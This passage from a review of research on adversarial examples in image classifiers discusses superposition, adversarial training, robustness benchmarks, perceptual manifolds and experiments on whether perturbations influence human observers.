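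The proposition doesn't explain why separately trained networks would learn the same layout. Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the data determine the layout, because features that often occur together need to be arranged to interfere less. They trained toy networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the layouts varied freely and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same layout and 98% transferred.

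Training on the same data can lead two networks to store their features in the same arrangement, and so to share an accidental weakness. This may be why the training data matter so much for transfer between real networks. It also means that an attack can transfer without adding true evidence for the new class.

### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For every successful attack, they used the gradients of the class scores to estimate how far the perturbation pushed each score. They compared these estimates with the pushes expected from the overlaps alone, $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$, where $s$ is the original class and $t$ is the new one. They left out $s$ and $t$, for which agreement is automatic. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted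 class from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between two class vectors, and the attack budget is 2/255.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Overlap | Correlation of the two lists | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
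| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation shows that the overlaps shape what an attack does to the other classes, but not that they cause the attack to succeed. Arora et al. make the same criticism, noting that the attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability and that the analysis of deep networks covers only the last layer.

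The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap between classes, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points and fell from 20% to 15% as a share of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low. The figures are equally strong evidence against overlap in the last layer as the explanation, though overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and accept that it may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity.

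Strong weight decay can also crowd the class vectors. In transformers without a narrow layer, increasing it reduced the number of dimensions that the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation measures the form of the attacks and not how easily they succeed, so it is only indirect evidence that weight decay could make networks more fragile. Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay made a small network more robust.

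The shared layouts also depend on how the networks are trained. Separately trained CIFAR-10 transformers arranged the classes in similar ways, with cats near dogs. Stevinson and colleagues then started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs. It made almost no errors on CIFAR-10, but the order of the classes varied at random between runs. The toy explanation of transfer may therefore not apply to the last layer of very accurate networks.

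### Width, depth and the number of features

In 2022, Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. If narrow layers force features to overlap more, this seems to be evidence against the idea that overlap makes networks less robust.

The strength of this evidence against the hypothesis depends on where the network stores its features. If every layer has to carry the same information about the image, a narrow layer must pack it more tightly. But if a deep network spreads the same features over more layers, it may have no more features per unit than a shallow one. Depth also changes what a network can compute, which could affect robustness in other ways.

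The toy experiments have a related weakness, because a network that stores more features also gives an attacker more features to change, which could make it more vulnerable even if the features didn't overlap. The toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues address this better than the reconstruction models, because among classifiers with a similar number of classes, vulnerability depended heavily on the number of dimensions.

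Adversarial training could also reduce superposition merely as a side effect of storing fewer features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the toy experiment of Gorton and Lewis and found that the adversarially trained models stored fewer features. In another test, 30 of the 100 features were strong, with values of up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

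Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. On this account, robustness may come from losing fragile features, with less overlap as a consequence. The dropped features also interfered more with the others, so the reduced overlap could contribute to robustness too. The result is less surprising given how strong the attacks were relative to the weak features. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature could have. An attack could overwrite any weak feature completely, so these features were of little use to a model trained on such attacks.

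### Measuring superposition in trained networks

The weight-based count of features per dimension doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the weights of a layer would quadruple the count but leave every predicted label the same. This problem doesn't arise in the reconstruction models, because they use the same weights to store and read the features.

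Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure based on sparse autoencoders. They compute the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each dictionary direction, and from these shares the effective number of features,

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this measure on toy models with known features and found a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

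They then measured how adversarial training affects superposition in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effect depended on the task and the network, although adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere if superposition causes vulnerability. With only two classes, the effective number of features rose by up to a factor of two. With ten classes it usually fell, by up to 60%, and the drops were largest in the early layers. The number of features fell in narrow networks and rose in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the later ones gained many.

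Robustness can therefore improve while this measure of superposition rises, which contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis. This may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result. Their networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, and adversarial training should reduce the number of features on such a hard task, based on the pattern Bereska and colleagues found.

The measure counts features per unit but doesn't record the angles between them, and the harm an attacker can do depends on those angles. A network could store more features after adversarial training and still be safer if they were better arranged. The count also depends on the autoencoder. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary with too little pressure towards sparsity, the count kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces. They therefore recommend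 comparing only networks measured with identical settings.

### Useful features with accidental effects

Superposition supports part of the cooperative reading. An attack disturbs real features that the network uses to label natural images, so attacks and correct classification share directions. But one feature's effect on the readout of another is a by-product of how the network stores them. More evidence for "ship" can raise the "car" score in a particular network without being evidence for "car".

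Most attacks on overlapping features would combine changes that any classifier should respond to with changes that work only because of how the features are laid out. In the example with four classes, half of the perturbation's squared length goes into raising the evidence for the new class and lowering it for the old one, which should affect any classifier. The other half goes into changing the evidence for the two remaining classes, which works only because of the layout.

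Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. This could also explain why new networks learn from perturbed images with wrong labels, as in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. If the attacks towards one class start from many different classes, much of the interference averages out, but the evidence for the target class appears every time. A new network could learn the correct association from that evidence. The experiment's success therefore doesn't rule out superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability.

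The two accounts make different predictions about defences. Jetley and colleagues argue that a network can't discard its vulnerable directions without becoming less accurate. If interference is the problem, a network with more dimensions could keep all its features and store them further apart, becoming more robust without losing accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, extra dimensions in the last layer improved accuracy and separated the classes but left the networks almost as easy to fool. A decisive test would also have to separate the features in the earlier layers, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that in a large network.

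## Networks trained to resist perturbations

Jetley and colleagues argue that a network can't discard its vulnerable directions without becoming less accurate. Adversarial training makes networks less vulnerable, so researchers can check this claim by measuring how the networks' accuracy changes.

In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the budget, averaged over the training images. If the loss is roughly linear around an image, that highest loss under an L-infinity budget of ε is

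$$L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The sum penalizes every slope. For a CIFAR-10 image and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, an average slope of only 0.01 per pixel value adds 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, to the loss. This is about the total loss of a network that gives the correct class a probability of 38%. Responding to a pixel that carries little information about the class now raises the loss more than it lowers it.

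### Flatter boundaries and clearer gradients

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have flatter and more distant boundaries than ordinary ones. Flatness seems to contribute to robustness, not just result from it. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on the curvature of its loss instead of with adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, lists its robust accuracy as 38.50%, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

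Adversarial training also changes how a network's loss gradient looks when drawn as an image. The gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, but Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradient of an adversarially trained network follows the edges and outlines of the object. They also found that large perturbations computed from this gradient make the image resemble the class the network now assigns to it.

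Gradients that resemble natural images don't guarantee robustness, however. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) trained a network to have such gradients. On RobustBench, the network has 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table shows progress in adversarial training. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet.

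| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top of RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top of RobustBench | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Top of RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leading networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet use a method called MeanSparse, and their scores may slightly overstate their robustness. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the method lowered this to 73.10%.

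Progress on the leaderboard has slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the leaderboard's newest network dated from 2024. It also found that the listed networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These averages include old and weak entries. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The best ordinary classifiers are still well ahead, at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

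Larger networks and more computation improve robustness, but Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the current CIFAR-10 leader with 300 million additional synthetic images. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of computation.

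In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who estimate that roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, people scored about 90% on these images. If so, the usual perturbation budget is large enough to change what some of these small images show, and the target should be about 90% instead of 100%. The leading network, at about 74%, is then about 16 percentage points short.

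### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li have a theory of what adversarial training removes. According to Microsoft Research's summary of their paper, *Feature Purification* (2020), they assume that every image combines a few features from a long list. They prove that during ordinary training, each unit of a ReLU network learns its main feature plus a faint blend of very many others, which they call a dense mixture. The mixture correlates with the average of the training inputs but hardly at all with any particular one.

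A hypothetical example shows how small weights on many features can help an attacker. Suppose there are 3,000 features in perpendicular directions, and a photograph contains 30 of them, each with strength 1. Thirty units respond, one per feature, and their sum gives a class score of 30. Now give each of these units an extra weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on every feature, using the same signs in all 30 units. On the photograph the signs mostly cancel, so the extra weights typically change the score by about 1.6. An attacker can shift all 3,000 features by 0.01, each in the direction of its extra weight's sign. This changes the score by 30 × 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 9, with a perturbation only a tenth as long as the photograph. A perturbation of the same length that changed only the 30 features in the photograph would move the score by 3.

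Adversarial training shrinks the mixtures and leaves the main features in place, which is the "purification" of the title. This resembles the superposition account, but here the network has enough room for all the features. The interference comes from how training sets the weights, so a network could get rid of it and still store as many features.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers and some other simple models can't resist perturbations of reasonable size on such data, even when they classify every clean input correctly. They argue that a network needs its non-linearity to become robust, contrary to the worry that complexity itself makes networks fragile.

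The evidence from real networks is mostly visual. Perturbations computed on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks look like random dots, while those computed on adversarially trained ones look like blurred grey versions of objects. Pictures of what individual units respond to also become cleaner after adversarial training. One that had shown a horse mixed with other patterns then shows mostly a horse. Other accounts predict much the same pictures, including that of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training removes predictive but fragile features.

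The two accounts predict different losses of accuracy on clean images. Removing dense mixtures should reduce accuracy very little, because they have a negligible effect on such images, whereas removing predictive features should reduce it somewhat. The gaps that Bunzel measured therefore suggest that purification is at most part of what happens. Allen-Zhu and Li call their results provisional and note that natural images have much richer structure than their model, so the mixtures in real networks may have some structure too.

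### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues look at all the images to which a network gives a certain label, including those that resemble nothing. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D \mid p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives the class and $D$ is the number of input values.

To sample this set, they start from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises $\ln p(c \mid x)$ fastest, clip the values to the legal range, and stop when $p(c \mid x)$ passes 0.9. Repeating this from new noise gives up to a million images per class.

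They then ask in how many directions the images vary. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in each of a thousand others, the ratio is only 110, because it weights each direction by its share of the variance.

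The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for the photographs of a class. On ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for the manifold of an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for the photographs. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference between machines and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

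Their explanation of adversarial examples follows from it. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills so much of the input space that any image must be close to it. They make this precise for an idealised manifold, a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

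where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. The first term comes from the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second is the distance that remains along its own directions after subtracting the radius. In 3,072 dimensions, with radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a real network's manifold, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

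The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust, and the average squared distance from the starting noise rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

Samples from most of these manifolds look like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only for a few classes with low ratios. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, they appeared for the horse, dog and deer classes, which had ratios between 80 and 140.

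Salvatore and colleagues also examined CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Here the manifold consists of all images that score at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1 for a given text. The manifolds for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters had ratios above 135,000. They took this as a sign that CLIP's manifolds fill almost the whole space whatever the text means. But photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a simple description, so the manifold for "bedroom" may contain hardly any photographs of bedrooms, which makes it doubtful that this manifold represents CLIP's concept of a bedroom.

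### What the participation ratio measures

The number of dimensions can't distinguish one network's manifold from another's, because the manifolds of robust and ordinary networks all have 3,072. A network's class probability changes continuously with the input, so any image above the 0.9 threshold is surrounded by a small 3,072-dimensional ball of images that also exceed it. Salvatore and colleagues don't discuss this. Networks differ in how the sampled images spread out, but that depends on the sampling as well as the manifold.

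For ordinary networks, the starting noise may account for nearly the whole result. The samples hardly move before they reach the threshold, as the near-zero distances show. For $N$ images of pure noise that no one has altered, the participation ratio is about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}.$$

With a million images, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for the two ordinary networks. The ordinary networks' samples also have a flat power spectrum, like white noise.

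Ordinary networks often give CIFAR-10 photographs a confidence of 95% or more, so most photographs of cats lie inside the "cat" manifold. Sampling the manifold with those photographs instead would give a very different ratio, about 10.

An almost invisible change can make an ordinary network confidently classify nearly any noise image as a cat, though no such change would convince a person. This result still shows how short the distance is from noise to an image the network classifies as a cat, but the ratio adds little to that finding.

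For robust networks the ratio is more informative, because the images move a long way and end up resembling one another. But the method varied with the network, since Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add momentum or noise to the search, mostly for the more robust networks. The search failed for two combinations of network and class. They acknowledge that climbing the gradient tends to exaggerate features in the samples, and that the nearest-neighbour figures are only lower bounds. These figures kept rising as they added samples, although the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

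Robust networks typically give the photographs they classify correctly a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7, so the 0.9 threshold excludes most photographs and keeps more extreme images. Dividing all of a network's class scores by ten would shrink or empty its manifolds without changing any label or the robust accuracy. Part of the correlation between robustness and the ratio could therefore reflect how confident the networks are.

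A high dimension alone also does not bring a set close to other images, and the drop to 50 depends on the large radii. A ball of radius 1 has the full 3,072 dimensions, but by the ellipsoid formula its expected squared distance from a random image is still about 468, compared with 509 to 512 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, depending on the ellipsoid's radius.

Even a squared distance of 50 is too far to explain the usual attacks, because a perturbation within the 8/255 budget has a squared length of at most about 3. The manifolds of the most robust networks are also too far away, at squared distances in the hundreds from noise and only slightly less from photographs in the one class checked. Attacks within the budget still fool these networks on about a fifth of the test images, because an attacker only has to put a wrong class narrowly ahead, which is much easier than reaching 90% confidence.

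### Photographs and human categories

The comparison also needs a human perceptual manifold, and Salvatore and colleagues use collections of photographs in its place. People would accept far more images as cats than these collections contain, including drawings, blurred pictures and photographs with added noise. A little noise in any direction doesn't stop people from seeing a cat, so the set of images they accept as cats also has 3,072 dimensions.

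Noise alone wouldn't close the gap in the participation ratio, though. Adding independent noise with as much total variance as the photographs would raise the ratio from 10 to only about 40, because the photographs' variation would still be concentrated in a few directions. Nobody knows how much drawings and other unusual images would add. Finding out would require sampling the images that people accept in the same way as those a network accepts, and Salvatore and colleagues ran no tests on people.

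In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust ImageNet networks to favour different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Many of the pictures look odd, but two people agreed on 81.3% of them on average. People therefore also classify some images other than photographs consistently.

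Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be about half, since exactly one of the two networks used for each picture matches a person's choice, but the four could have differed more from one another. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the pictures, and Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 agreed more. All 17 rank near the top of the leaderboard, so the comparison can't rule out a difference between robust and ordinary networks.

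### Correlation and cause

Salvatore and colleagues claim to show causation only in the ellipsoid model, although they later describe high dimension as the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. Across the 18 real networks they found a correlation, and adversarial training could produce both of the correlated properties. It reduces the slopes of the class scores, which makes test images harder to attack. A search that starts from noise must also travel further to reach high confidence, so it has more opportunity to replace the noise with patterns that the samples share.

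None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension. A more direct test would be to lower it by some means other than adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

The correlation also has exceptions. One of the networks has a robust accuracy of 43%, but its ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore be substantially robust even when its samples vary in almost as many directions as pure noise.

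### Accuracy without the vulnerability

Robust networks contradict the strongest version of the claim that accuracy and vulnerability always go together. The leading CIFAR-10 network is about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's ordinary network, but its robust accuracy is 74 points higher. Two entries that combine an ordinary network with a robust one beat the leaderboard's ordinary network on both measures. One of them, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

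These comparisons favour the robust networks, which are larger and were also trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares more closely matched networks, using the same architectures trained on 100 ImageNet classes at several attack budgets. For a ResNet-50, training at the smallest budget raised robust accuracy from 45.92% to 73.60% and clean accuracy from 79.00% to 79.28%. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points for two of the other three architectures and fell by 2.5 points for VGG-16.

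Much of an ordinary network's sensitivity is therefore unnecessary for accuracy, as we would expect if that sensitivity came from dense mixtures, interference or noise in the training set. This is compatible with the results of Jetley and colleagues, who removed directions from networks that had already learned to rely on them.

Larger budgets reduced clean accuracy. With a budget twelve times the smallest, the ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell to 69.88%, and all the other architectures lost between 7 and 16 points. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues predicts such a loss when the robust features don't fully determine the class. But a larger budget also makes training harder, and networks with more capacity or more training data might lose less.

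## Experiments with human observers

Most transfer experiments test a perturbation on another network, often one trained on similar images by similar methods. Human vision is a harder test because it shares no weights or training set with any network. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network shouldn't push people towards the class the attacker chose, but one that contains real evidence for that class might have some effect.

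If an adversarial image does not fool people, the result is hard to interpret. The change that made the classifier label the panda a "gibbon" was about the smallest an image file can record, and the eye may not transmit it to the brain. Researchers have therefore used larger perturbations, or tasks that can detect a very slight influence on people's responses.

### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random noise. After each photograph, the person chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People given so little time make mistakes on unaltered photographs too, so even a weak influence can change the error rate.

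They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, since perturbations that fool many networks transfer better. Some of the networks received the image through a filter that blurs it as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre. Each perturbation had an L-infinity size of 32 grey levels, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People can notice a change this large, but with unlimited time they generally still saw the original class.

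A visible perturbation could cause errors just by degrading the image, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph. The upside-down perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels given by two networks that were not used to create the perturbations, while the upright ones succeeded 57 to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) republished the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

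This control has a gap, because only the upright perturbation lines up with the object and can obscure its edges. Another condition avoids this problem. People saw a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of 40 grey levels towards "cat" or "dog", and had to choose one of the two. For all three pairs of classes, they picked the target class significantly more than half of the time. Obscuring an aeroplane doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbations must have contained something that people associate with the target class. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

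### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used perturbations of 2 to 16 grey levels and removed the time limit. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine their choice. Each person made 96 choices online. The table gives the average bias over all perturbation sizes.

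| The two versions of the photograph | People | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards its own class, and away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class, and with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class, and towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

A perturbation towards "cat" might merely sharpen a picture of a cat, which could explain the result in the first row. In the mirrored comparison, the version with the aligned perturbation looked more distorted, although a separate control experiment indicated that people weren't choosing by distortion. The comparison between two wrong classes is the most convincing, because a general preference for the sharper or the noisier picture can't explain its result. People saw the same kind of pair under two different questions,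 such as which version was more like a cat and which was more like a truck, and their choices changed with the question.

The effect on people is nevertheless tiny. With perturbations of 2 grey levels towards two wrong classes, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. If observers guess at random whenever the perturbations have no influence, the perturbations determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

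A forced choice can also reveal a bias too small to change what people think an image shows. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed images, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 grey levels. One photograph of an omelette can look very slightly more cat-like than another and still look like an omelette. The bias therefore doesn't undermine the argument that human vision is exempt from the theorems about high-dimensional spaces.

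Veerabadran and colleagues also used unusual perturbations, which they computed on six networks at once and required to keep working when the image was rotated, resized or shifted. Both requirements favour patterns that many classifiers respond to, so the experiments don't show how much class information is in a perturbation from an ordinary attack on one network.

The shared sensitivity doesn't seem to depend on a network's resemblance to the brain. Perturbations from vision transformers biased people's choices, as did those from convolutional networks, whose structure is loosely modelled on the visual system. In a direct comparison at 16 grey levels, 396 people more often chose the transformers' version as the better example of the target class. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with more edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude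 that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In most of the experiments, participants saw an image, were told that a machine had classified it, and guessed which label the machine had given. The wrong options were usually labels of other images in the set.

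Five of the experiments used "fooling images", patterns that don't look like any familiar object but that a network labels "bagel" or "robin" with high confidence. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because there is no original object for the network to misclassify. The other three used handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of visible noise near one corner, and computer-generated objects with altered surfaces.

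Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of people matched the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this percentage is a poor measure of how often people and machines agree. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person needed only two matches to count as agreeing with the machine, and half of the people with a single match were counted too. About 45% of people guessing at random would therefore count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues instead computed the average agreement from the same data.

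| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, eight choices | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
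| Altered digits, nine choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the machine's class or only rule out implausible answers. They showed 200 people ten of the fooling images, each with four labels. People agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images when the three wrong labels were random, but on only 28.5% when the researchers chose wrong labels that shared colours or shapes with the image, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the wrong labels for an orange curve that the network called a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

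Equally plausible alternatives will lower agreement, but the network had the same alternatives among its 1,000 classes and was still more than 99% confident. People evidently noticed features that fit the class but could not identify the class from them. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used a gradient attack on AlexNet or ResNet-18 to make their own static-like images. Agreement was at chance overall and was not significantly above chance for any single image.

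None of this is strong evidence about small perturbations of photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation in general, because networks also make mistakes after changes of colour or pose that people see clearly.

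### Shapes in averaged perturbations

An ordinary perturbation might contain a recognisable pattern hidden by noise specific to one network. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to remove that noise by averaging. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes on each of 270 networks, using ten copies of each photograph per network with slightly different random noise added to each copy. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph.

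A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, but averaging the perturbations across networks often revealed the outline of the original object as a photographic negative. Adding this negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. To test how recognisable the outlines were, Menn and colleagues enhanced the averaged perturbations for display and had a group of twelve people label each quarter of them, choosing from the 20 classes. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. They did not show people the single-network perturbations, but VGG-16 labelled only 5.5% of those correctly and 56% of the averaged ones.

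The averaged perturbations also reduced accuracy more than perturbations from a single network. Menn and colleagues changed every pixel by plus or minus 0.02, about five grey levels, and tested four networks that had not contributed to the average. These networks' accuracy fell from 81.8% on clean photographs to 13.2% with the averaged perturbations, compared with 63.3% with perturbations computed on one ResNet-50. An earlier version of the work, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), reported that random noise of the same size had no effect on the networks' decisions.

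To test whether the recognisable parts cause the drop in accuracy, they cut each averaged perturbation along the outline of the object. The part inside the outline reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The part outside covered a larger area but reduced accuracy only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. This shows more about where the networks are sensitive than about what they respond to. The part inside the outline still contains any noise the averaging left, and a network that recognises objects should be more sensitive to changes on the object, whether or not those changes form a shape.

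Averaging can also make a minor component look dominant. If the parts specific to each network are independent, averaging 270 of them shrinks them by a factor of √270, or about 16. A shared pattern that was only a tenth as long as the network-specific part would then be about 1.6 times as long as what remains of that part. The shapes are therefore good evidence that networks share something people can recognise, but most of any one perturbation could still be specific to its network.

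The shapes in these untargeted attacks belong to the original class, so they show that the attacks weaken real evidence for the right answer. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues depends on evidence for the new class. Menn and colleagues found some evidence of this kind in targeted attacks between similar classes. A hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes. They chose similar classes because networks differ in how they turn, say, a car into a snake, and these changes tend to cancel out when the perturbations are averaged. They did not test the targeted perturbations on people.

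### Changes that people do see

Robust networks have gradients that look more like objects, so perturbations computed on them might affect people more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with perturbations computed on ResNet-50s, one trained normally and the others adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

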